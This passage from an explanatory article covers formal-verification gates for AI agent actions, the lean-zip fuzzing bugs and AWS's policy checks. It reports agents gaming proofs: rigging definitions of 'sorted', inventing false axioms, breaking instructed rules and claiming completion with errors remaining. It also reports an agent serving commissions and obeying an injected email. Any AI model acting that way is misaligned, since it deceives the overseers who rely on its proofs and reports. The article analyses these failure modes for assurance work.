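# How formal verification and proof-based assurance of AI decisions can fail

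## What a proof about an automated decision establishes

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a computer can check, that a program or system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed it for hardware, compilers and cryptographic software, where a single mistake can do serious damage. Researchers and companies now also apply it to single decisions by AI systems, such as making a payment, trading shares, approving a loan or releasing a document. The AI proposes an action, which takes effect only if a computer can confirm that it obeys a fixed set of rules, so nobody has to trust the AI. Even if a language model misreads its instructions or follows hostile text hidden in an email, the rules still hold, because no valid proof exists for an action that breaks them.

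Such a system can nevertheless do harm while every check it makes succeeds. How that happens depends on what the proof takes for granted.

### From a proposed action to a permitted one

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps. The family wants a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps total spending at 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and restricts bookings to hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through a few tools, such as one that books a hotel. It must attach a proof to each tool call showing that the call complies with the contract. A small program, the proof checker (also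 called the kernel), checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise the call is blocked, and the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

In the illustration, the agent serves the agency's interests and tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Nobody has rated that hotel, so the statement the agent would have to prove is false, and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, asks again and gets the same 5 from the record, then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. When an email tells it to send the passport to a different address, its attempt to do so also fails. The Airlock detects neither the commission nor the trick in the email, and it doesn't need to, because an action without a valid proof is blocked whatever the reason behind it.

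The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. This matters, since an agent that could choose its own statement could submit a flawless proof of something irrelevant. The statement covers every outcome that the tool might produce. Write D(i, s, s′) for "a call with input i, made in state s, can lead to state s′", and C(s′) for "state s′ respects the contract". The agent must prove:

∀s′: D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)

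In words, every state the call can lead to respects the contract. The agent must prove this for every contract-respecting starting state consistent with what it can see, and must also prove that the call can lead to at least one state s′. Without the second requirement, a call that the tool's model does not describe would pass, because a claim about all outcomes is trivially true when there are none.

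The arrangement is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, to show that 8,051 is not prime, someone who tries the primes in order as divisors succeeds only at the twenty-third, 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, whoever writes a formal proof must choose its lines from endless possibilities, while the checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. Designers can therefore leave finding the proof to the untrusted AI and keep the trusted checker small.

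### Where the idea came from and how far it has spread

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system to run small programs from untrusted sources inside its own protected memory. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and each program's supplier provides a proof that the program obeys it. The operating system checks the proof once, then runs the program at full speed with no further checks. In tests with packet filters, which pick out particular messages from network traffic, checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

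They called the method proof-carrying code. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described it more fully. The producer and the recipient of a program each compute a logical formula from it. If the formula is true, the program is safe. The producer proves the formula, and the recipient checks the proof against its own copy of the formula. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof on the way, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The recipient has to trust both the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the safety policy.

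*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applies the method to requests instead of programs. In its example, Alice asks Bob's file server for permission to read a file and must prove that Bob's policy entitles her to read it. Her proof has five premises. Three come from Bob's policy, which states that he trusts Charlie to certify who owns each key, that a certain key is Charlie's, and that Alice controls access to the file. The other two are digital signatures, one by Charlie and one by Alice. Here "A controls F" means "if A says F, then F is true". Bob's trust in another party is therefore an assumption of the proof, and the logic provides no way to test whether that trust is wise.

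Appel and Felten chose a logic so expressive that no general procedure can find proofs for all its true statements. The person making a request therefore has to supply the proof. The approach later became known as proof-carrying authorization because it governs access more than identity. Bauer, Schneider and Felten built it into a standard web server.

Proofs have since become easier to produce. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents wrote over three million lines of machine-checked proof about the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. The proofs are written in Lean, the formal proof language that Ciliberto and colleagues also use, which has its own checker. An AI that can write such proofs can also, in principle, write one for each action it takes.

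Several designs published in 2026 rely on a version of this. Rashie and Rashi (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, propose allowing a financial agent's trade only if Lean's checker establishes that the trade satisfies the firm's rules. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has the agent write its intended action in a strict format, which a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) tests against safety axioms. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes work at NVIDIA on the permissions of long-running agents. In this literature, "proof" does not always mean a logical proof. The "Justification Proof" of He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, is a structured record of a proposed action, its context and the applicable policy, which several evaluators then approve or reject.

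Products in use are simpler. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with rules translated into logic. In March 2026 it also released a control for agents, described in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026), in which a gateway intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against rules in a formal policy language. The call doesn't need to include a proof, because the rules are simple enough for the gateway to check directly. As far as the published work shows, only research prototypes produce a separate proof for every action. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. Most of the projects they list under it, such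 as a proven limit on how much data an agent can upload, have yet to be built.

### The form of the guarantee

Three terms make it possible to state what any of these systems delivers. The *specification* is the formal statement of what a program or decision must satisfy, such as the clauses of the travel contract. A *premise* is a statement that the proof assumes and does not establish, such as a hotel's rating, an applicant's income or a market price. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the compiler that turned it into machine code, the hardware, the software that reads the inputs, the keys that sign them. The guarantee then has this form:

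*If the premises are true and the trusted base works, the decision satisfies the specification.*

When a premise is false, that sentence remains true, but it no longer protects anybody.

Ciliberto and colleagues name six assumptions behind their theorem that the contract protects the real world and not only the Airlock's records. Two of them are that the checker accepts only true statements and that the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do. A third, *fidelity*, requires the records to remain a valid description of the world. If a hotel charges a fee that the payment record does not include, the proof about the budget uses the wrong amount. A fourth, *adequacy*, requires that whenever the records are valid and satisfy the contract, the parties have the protection they wanted. A contract that omits an important clause does not meet this requirement, even if the Airlock enforces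 it strictly.

Premises deserve particular suspicion because interested parties can influence some of their sources. In the travel contract, a language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the contract treats its ratings as true. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. Other premises come from the AI whose action is being checked. In an example policy in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a bulk discount depends on the customer's tier, which arrives in a signed token, and on the order size, which the language model fills in.

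In the trading design, a successful check proves that an order is within limits calculated from the figures the system holds. Rashie and Rashi overstate this when they write that the design would give regulators mathematical proof that erroneous orders cannot reach the market. If the figure for the firm's available capital is out of date, an oversized order can pass. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more careful about its scheme for releasing high-risk actions. It lists what a successful check leaves open: whether the recorded intent matches what the person wanted, whether the evidence is true, whether some other route avoids the check, whether the system carries out the action faithfully, and whether the result in the outside world is the right one.

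### A loan, line by line

An invented example shows where the assumptions sit. A lender lets an AI approve loans under one rule: the applicant's monthly income must be at least three times the monthly repayment. In logic, for every applicant x:

approved(x) → income(x) ≥ 3 × repayment(x)

Ana applies for a loan with a repayment of 1,100 euros a month. A payroll company has signed a statement that she earns 3,600. The AI proposes to approve the loan, so it must prove that income(Ana) ≥ 3 × repayment(Ana). Its proof uses Appel and Felten's way of handling trust.

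| Line | Statement | Why the checker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key K belongs to the payroll company | **Assumed**, from the lender's records |
| 2 | If the payroll company states an income, that is the income | **Assumed**, because the lender chose to trust the company |
| 3 | Key K signed "income(Ana) = 3,600" | **Assumed**, once software has tested the signature |
| 4 | The payroll company states that income(Ana) = 3,600 | Follows from 1 and 3 |
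| 5 | income(Ana) = 3,600 | Follows from 2 and 4 |
| 6 | repayment(Ana) = 1,100 | **Assumed**, from the lender's loan calculator |
| 7 | 3,600 ≥ 3 × 1,100 | Arithmetic |
| 8 | income(Ana) ≥ 3 × repayment(Ana) | Follows from 5, 6 and 7 |

For a rule this simple, the lender could skip the proof and have a program compare the two numbers, but the result would depend on the same four assumptions. Proofs become worth the effort when a rule involves hidden information or many possible outcomes, and the assumptions are then harder to spot.

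The table does not list every assumption. The lender also assumes that the formula expresses its policy, that the checker works, and that the rest of its software acts properly on the approval. Ana's loan can go wrong in five ways, none of which contradicts the guarantee.

1. Part of the system was never covered. The approval is correct, but the program that collects repayments takes 1,100 euros every week instead of every month.
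2. Somebody mistranslated the rule. The lender's written policy meant income after tax and the formula uses income before tax. Ana takes home 2,900 euros, which is less than the 3,300 she needs.
3. A premise is false. Ana's pay fell to 2,400 euros last month and the payroll company signed the old figure. The signature is genuine and every later line follows from it.
4. The checker is wrong. An error in its arithmetic lets it accept that 3,000 is at least 3,300. Such an error, a *soundness bug*, exposes every lender that uses the same checker, and even Lean accepted false proofs in 2026.
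5. Many correct approvals do harm together. Four lenders each grant Ana a loan at 1,100 euros a month. Each applied a *local check*, a test of one decision without regard to the others, and each was right, but Ana now owes 4,400 euros a month on an income of 3,600.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that shows that a system meets its safety requirements. The aviation industry uses very little formal proof for that step and relies mainly on code review, automated code analysis and testing. The paper traces all such accidents to the earlier step of making sure that the requirements cover the hazards. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. On this record, proof strengthens the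 step that has failed least. The problem is probably worse for AI agents than for flight computers, which do not look for gaps in their requirements. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, an agent that optimises within the clauses of a contract is pushed towards cases where the clauses differ from the intended protection.

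## A verified compression program that could still be crashed

The simplest of the five ways Ana's loan can go wrong is that the proof doesn't cover the part that fails. A well-documented example comes from ordinary software. In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib library, and proved it correct. Many programs use zlib to compress and restore data. Within weeks, another AI agent found a 156-byte file that could crash lean-zip. It also found a serious memory error in the software that lean-zip runs on. Neither discovery contradicts anything the agents proved.

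### What the theorem covers

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how the program came about. De Moura started the Lean project in 2013. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude convert zlib from the programming language C to Lean, with little human guidance and no special tools. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format and ran it against zlib's existing tests, which it passed. Claude then stated the program's key properties as theorems and proved them. The main theorem holds for every piece of data and every compression level:

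size(data) < 2³⁰ bytes → decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

In words, compressing less than a gibibyte of data (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing the result gives back the original. De Moura calls the size condition an artefact of how Claude built the proof. The proof used a fixed allowance of steps, known as fuel, and Claude picked a size limit for which the allowance was enough. In a later version, which Lean's developers showed in a talk in June 2026, the caller sets a maximum output size in place of the fixed limit.

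The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. A damaged or malicious file may contain bytes that the compressor would never produce, and the theorem doesn't cover such a file. It also doesn't guarantee compression, since a program that copied its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the same formula. The evidence that lean-zip handles real zlib files came partly from running the old test suite, not from a proof.

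### A weekend of hostile files

In April 2026 a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip and published the results as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The programmer first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The programmer also removed an optional link to the original C library, leaving only the Lean code.

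The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They covered six entry points to the program, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. The agent also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. Over 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers found one memory vulnerability and four inputs that crashed the program. The vulnerability was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on to reserve memory and read files. The agent found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip itself. It did not know about the proofs when it called the program "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

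That is a good result, but the theorem explains only part of it. The agent attributed the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any Lean program, proved or not. The tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem is about getting the right data back.

### Two faults from one number

A ZIP archive contains a directory that lists its files and the compressed size of each. Both faults begin with that size field. Lean-zip's archive parser, the module that reads the directory, passed the stated size to the runtime as the number of bytes to read, without comparing it to the size of the archive.

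If a 156-byte archive lists a file size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), the runtime tries to reserve more memory than the computer has, and the program crashes. An attacker could use such files to keep a service from working (a denial of service). The standard unzip program checks the stated size against the real file first. The agents hadn't proved any theorems about the parser.

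A larger number does something worse. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array needs a 24-byte header. It did this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest size that the field can hold, the result was:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

So the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file into that space with a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Whatever did not fit overwrote neighbouring memory. Attackers have long used errors of this type, called heap buffer overflows, to take control of programs. The tester found the fault in every version of Lean 4 up to the 11 April version and could trigger it with a five-line program unrelated to compression.

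Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug in the runtime. According to the release notes for Lean 4.29.1 (2026), dated 14 April, the runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it reserves memory, and an impossible request produces an out-of-memory error. The release did not change lean-zip's parser, which needs its own check of the stated size. If the parser had contained that check from the start, this archive could not have reached the bug.

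### Whether this was a bug in a verified program

The title of the tester's article annoyed some programmers, who took it to mean that Lean had accepted a bad proof. They pointed out that the memory error was in the runtime, which executes programs, and not in the kernel, which checks proofs, and that the parser was unverified code. Others answered that people run whole programs. A user who loses money because of a memory error will not care which layer it was in, especially if the software was advertised as verified.

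The first group is right about the proof. No execution corrupted data by compressing and decompressing it, and the parser's crash does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover archives. The overflow is more serious. Applying a Lean theorem to a running program depends on the compiled program computing what its Lean text defines, and a program whose memory has been overwritten may compute anything. The trusted base failed, so the guarantee no longer applied.

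Lean had checked only a statement about two functions. Yet in their June talk, two months after the test, Lean's developers still summarised the project by saying that the AI had "proved the code correct". The article's title uses almost the same words to attack that claim.

Even a careful reader of the code can lose track of which parts were proved. The tester introduced the stripped program as purely verified code, so that any bug would be an error in something proved, and only later explained that the archive module had no theorems. A customer who sees the label "formally verified" has much less information. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use the phrase to mean many different things. He is optimistic about the technique, but the label alone gives him little confidence in a system.

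### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Researchers had seen this pattern before AI wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The protocols, or rules, that keep such servers in agreement are notoriously hard to program correctly. Each system came with a machine-checked proof that its code implemented its protocol correctly. They read the code, disturbed the network and the file system, and found 16 bugs.

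| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide a second command inside the data of its first |
| Verification tools | 3 | If a signal interrupted IronFleet's tools, they could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
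| The protocols themselves | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |

Most of the linking code's bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server, for instance, was written to expect a client's whole request from a single network read, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. Verdi also deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

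One of the eleven closely resembles the Lean overflow. The leading Verdi server crashed when another server, which had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, tried to catch up. A function from the verified code called itself once for every missing entry and ran out of stack, a limited area of memory in which each call takes up space. The proof did not take this limit into account, and its logic lets a function call itself any number of times.

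Fonseca and colleagues stress that the faulty parts, which connected the proofs to everything else, were small, typically a few hundred lines and a tiny share of the trusted base. The faulty share looks this small partly because they excluded bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware. They might therefore not have counted a fault like the one in Lean's memory allocator. They also acknowledge that three systems and sixteen bugs are a small sample.

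The study contrasts the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the many such bugs in mature systems without proofs, and concludes that verification works. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that this comparison is unfair and that the proper one is with systems whose makers spent the same resources on other techniques. That is a reasonable complaint about value for money, and the study cannot resolve it. But the complaint does not affect the finding about where the bugs were, and the cost of proofs has since dropped a great deal.

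For the remaining bugs, the researchers recommend testing the parts that the proofs assume are correct. Their testing tools automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The attack on lean-zip succeeded in much the same way, by sending strange files through unproved code.

### Proofs with their limits written in

A project from October 2026 extended how much of the software a proof covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already fuzzed these libraries with small test programs that pass them arbitrary bytes. Claude had to prove that such a program behaves safely on all inputs, whereas a fuzzer can only try many of them.

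According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim is limited to 239 entry points, the places where test programs pass data to the libraries. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). This holds within a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

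Even this narrow claim required a very long proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof for the Rocq proof checker, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library.

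The October proofs cover hostile files but don't establish that the output is right. Lean-zip's main theorem does guarantee the right output, but only for files that lean-zip made. An October-style proof covering lean-zip's archive reader and its runtime could not have succeeded, because the 156-byte file is a counterexample. The October project went further for one program. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format.

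Working on compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a main reason for proving things about finished programs. Leip's team has published a proof of a complete x86 Linux program, including its built-in standard C library. The type of processor matters because x86 is far more common in practice than RISC-V, and a proof about a RISC-V program does not carry over to the x86 program compiled from the same source.

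A stated limit also requires other software to enforce it. If a proof covers only inputs under 64 MB, that software has to reject a 65 MB file, and if it doesn't, the guarantee no longer applies. All programs that used lean-zip had to enforce its original limit of one gibibyte in the same way.

De Moura expects such gaps to close. If every component is proved against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction, and his plan for a fully verified set of basic software includes parsers and runtimes. That condition is hard to meet. Nobody had written down that lean-zip's parser must never request more bytes than the archive contains, so there was no shared specification for either side to meet. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifying,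 modelling and choosing assumptions. Once AI has proved the difficult core of a program correct, the remaining faults are likely to be in code that seemed too routine to prove, and in limits such as memory that the mathematical model omits.

A gate that checks an AI's actions also has code of this sort. Before it can check anything, it must parse a proposed action, and perhaps a proof, from an untrusted agent, and that text may be hostile. If the parser crashes, a gate that blocks by default stops every action, including legitimate ones, and the protection lasts only until somebody switches the gate off to restore service. Memory corruption is more dangerous, because an attacker who can overwrite the gate's memory may be able to change its verdict. Lean's repair matters a good deal for such a gate, even though it only makes the impossible request produce an error instead of an overflow.

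## Amazon's policy checks and the translation of rules into logic

The bugs in and around lean-zip lay in code that its theorem did not cover. With company rules, errors can arise earlier, when somebody translates the rules from ordinary prose into logic that a computer can check, a step known as *formalization*. If the translation is wrong, the checker may correctly confirm that a decision obeys a rule the company never had.

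AWS's Automated Reasoning checks use language models to translate rules into logic and a solver to do the checking. The product's documentation and a paper by its developers show fairly precisely at which step the proof starts.

### From a document to a finding

The product is part of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook or a set of lending rules. The system turns it into a *policy*, which consists of variables and rules, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains. The variables stand for the things that matter, such as the size of a loan, and each has a description in plain English. The rules are formulas about those variables, mostly of the form "if this, then that". One of AWS's examples requires a co-signer for large loans:

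loanAmount > 500,000 → requiresCosigner

When a chatbot answers a customer's question, several language models separately translate the exchange into the policy's variables. The customer's circumstances become premises and the chatbot's conclusion becomes a claim. If enough of the models agree, a solver searches for values that make the rules and premises true but the claim false. If no such values exist, the claim follows from the rules and premises, and the product returns "valid".

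AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this with a mortgage policy whose rules look at the down payment and the credit score. Suppose, with invented figures, that an applicant qualifies exactly when the down payment is at least 20% of the price and the credit score is at least 680. The chatbot's answers could then lead to these findings:

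| Answer | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are putting down 20% and your score is 710, so you qualify." | Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises |
| "Your score is 650, and you qualify." | Invalid | The rules contradict the claim |
| "You are putting down 20%, so you qualify." | Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on the credit score |
| "Your scores of 650 and 710 are the same, so you qualify." | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |
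| "Your deposit is fine, so you qualify." | Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about what "deposit" refers to |

Two further findings cover text that is too complex to process and text that the models could not translate.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product works in "detect mode only", so it returns findings and the customer's own application decides whether to show, rewrite or block an answer. AWS recommends showing valid answers and withholding invalid ones. AWS's separate gateway for agents, by contrast, blocks forbidden tool calls itself.

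The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a park with a low-season price, a discount for seniors and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough for a senior to get in. Two Claude models from 2025 judged this answer correct, but the solver found that the senior could get in by buying $15 worth of credits for $9, which brings the total with tax to $35.34.

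### A valid finding about a wrong translation

Now suppose a couple asks the mortgage chatbot about a house that costs 300,000 euros. They have saved 60,000, and their credit scores are 710 and 640. A footnote in the lender's document states that the lower score counts in a joint application. The chatbot overlooks it and tells them that they qualify. The check could go like this:

1. When the system built the policy, it missed the footnote. The policy has one variable for "the applicant's credit score" and no rule about couples.
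2. The language models translate the exchange as downPaymentShare = 0.20, creditScore = 710 and qualifies = true. They have treated all the savings as the down payment, although 9,000 euros must go on fees. That leaves 51,000, or 17% of the price.
3. The solver finds no way for the rules and premises to be true and the claim false. The finding is "valid".

The couple fails both tests under the lender's real rules. Only the third step has a mathematical guarantee, and it worked correctly. AWS says openly that the result is sound if the translation is correct, but it also describes the supporting rules that come with a valid finding as "mathematically verifiable proof of validity". An auditor who repeated the proof with a different solver would get the same answer, because both mistakes happened before the proof began.

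### The fake doctor's note

AWS's own example of this problem is a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The product might find this valid. If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note and none for whether the note is genuine, the models can translate everything except the word "fake":

- Rule: hasDoctorsNote → maySubmitLate
- Premise: hasDoctorsNote = true
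- Claim: maySubmitLate = true

The claim follows logically, but AWS explains that a valid result covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. The student admitted that the note was fake, and the translation left out that admission. This differs from a case in which an authorised source supplies false data, because nobody deceived the system.

AWS expects the product to list "fake doctor's note" among the premises it could not translate, and tells customers to treat untranslated text as a warning. When a check produces several findings, the overall result is the most serious one, but AWS's published ranking of seriousness does not include untranslated text. An application that reads only the overall result may therefore miss the warning and accept the excuse.

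The school could add a variable for whether the note is genuine, but the next student might bring a genuine note for the wrong week. Each new variable fixes one omission, and somebody has to notice that omission first.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's announcement promises "up to 99% verification accuracy" and does not define the phrase. The closest published measurement is the one by An and colleagues, who report that the product exceeds 99% *soundness*. In logic, a sound method never accepts a false conclusion. They use the word for a rate:

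soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

Their main test, on a set of questions and answers about policies, gave these results under the strictest setting, in which all three translating models had to agree:

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were not | 10 | 548 |

Ten wrong approvals out of 1,689 decisions is 0.6%, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Most of those decisions were refusals to approve, and a program that approved nothing would score 100%. For a person who has received an approved answer, the relevant ratio is 10 wrong out of 179 approvals, or about one in 18. The product approved only 15% of the valid answers, and its accuracy, the share of all answers it classified correctly, was 42.4%.

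An and colleagues chose this trade-off because they wanted wrong approvals to be rare, even if that meant rejecting good answers. But the product made wrong approvals only modestly rarer than a simpler method did. When they asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the answers directly, 8% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the product's, and the model approved more than twice as many valid answers. A gate that released a payment whenever an answer was judged valid would need a much lower error rate than either.

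### Rules that forbid nothing

Some mistranslations produce a rule that no decision can break. Suppose a company's policy reads, "Payments above 10,000 euros and payments below 1 euro need a second signature", because thieves often test a stolen account with a tiny payment. A translator that takes the word "and" literally would write, for every payment p:

(amount(p) > 10,000 ∧ amount(p) < 1) → secondSignature(p)

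No amount is both above 10,000 and below 1, so the condition never holds. The formula is therefore true of every payment, and a payment of 50,000 euros can go through without a second signature. Logicians call such a rule *vacuous*. The correct translation uses "or" (∨) instead of "and" (∧). A *weakened* specification still forbids something, but less than it should. For example, if the translator had kept only the first half of the sentence, the rule would require a second signature for large payments but not for tiny ones.

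A vacuous rule can look reasonable. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A lender that used these numbers in the rule "income − debts ≥ 0" would approve everybody, however large their debts. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found several mathematical problems whose meaning this kind of subtraction had changed.

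Machine translators can also turn a false statement into a vacuously true one. For *FaithformBench* (2026), researchers took a correct problem about a number x with 3ˣ = 5, changed its answer from 45 to 51, and gave it to Kimina, a translation model. Kimina had treated x as a real number in the correct version, but in the false version it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any answer, including 51, became provable. The researchers call this change from a false statement to a true one "silent correction". It would be an especially serious error for a company that checks its chatbot, because the check would mark wrong answers as valid.

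### Shortcuts and invented axioms

The mistakes so far have been accidents, but an AI agent that must produce a proof has an incentive to make the statement easier to prove, and may do so if it can influence the statement. Suppose an agent has to prove that a program returns a sorted list and is allowed to write the definition of "sorted" itself. If its definition counts every list as sorted, the proof takes one line and the checker correctly accepts it.

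*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a case from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026). In one swarm, a large group of AI agents doing research together, 34 of 71 Lean tasks (48%) passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. The figure comes from a single swarm, so it is not a general rate, but it shows that a system can report nearly twice as many successes as it has without any error in the checker.

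A cruder method is to assume what one cannot prove. An *axiom* is a statement that a checker accepts without proof, and every formal project needs some. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, describe a test in which an AI agent could add its own axioms. They removed the existing proofs from a library of cryptographic code that Signal uses and asked the agent to write new ones for 1,178 unproved statements. The work took 52 hours and cost $1,452. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the whole library.

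A manual audit found, however, that eleven of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and that ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. One of them stated that any sequence of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs succeeded locally but broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent had relied on the checker's output for individual modules, which showed none of these problems.

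Sun and colleagues gave the agent three rules: leave the specification alone, add no axioms and break no other module. A program enforced the first rule by comparing the specification with a saved copy, which kept the agent from weakening the specification through all 451 rounds of work. The other two rules existed only as instructions, and the agent broke both. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven statements for $45, so the false axioms were not a sign that the task was too hard.

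Sun and colleagues then built eight automatic checks. One rejects any new axiom, another re-verifies every file the agent has edited, and a third blocks changes to the checking tools. In the next main experiment, the agent also had to write the intermediate specifications. It finished in 11.4 hours, and the final version had exactly the 48 axioms that people had supplied. Without the checks and the rest of the system, the same model reported that it had finished when seven errors remained. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks stop only the kinds of cheating they listed. The checks also cannot show that the human-written specification was right.

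The travel agency's Airlock already follows part of this lesson because it writes the statement that the agent must prove. It must also control the definitions and axioms that the statement depends on, or the agent can change the statement's meaning without editing its text.

### How often translations are unfaithful

Most measurements come from mathematics, where researchers maintain large collections of problems translated into Lean to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five such collections. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across 10,318 entries and in 398 cases proved there was an error, such as a false statement or conditions that could never be met.

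These totals are not error rates, because the same problem often appears in several versions, many warnings are harmless, and half of the 398 proven defects are axioms in a single collection. A clearer estimate comes from the largest collection, FormalMath, which has 141 proven defects in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. The true rate must be higher, because the tools check for mechanical faults, not whether a well-formed statement matches the English. These were also published collections that other researchers were already using, and unfiltered translations are worse. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, when models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 collection, automatic screening for meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts found further errors in the rest.

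Such defects can stay hidden until somebody tries to exploit them. The AI system Aristotle solved the Lean version of Problem 124, one of many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

Company policies could be easier to translate than olympiad problems because they rarely need deep mathematics, or harder because a handbook's terms, such as "full-time" or "current address", may lack the agreed definitions that mathematical terms have. The approvals that An and colleagues counted are the best available evidence on this kind of text, but their one-in-18 figure doesn't separate translation errors from any other faults in the system.

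### Catching a bad translation

The remedies on offer catch different errors, and the couple with the two credit scores is a useful test for most of them.

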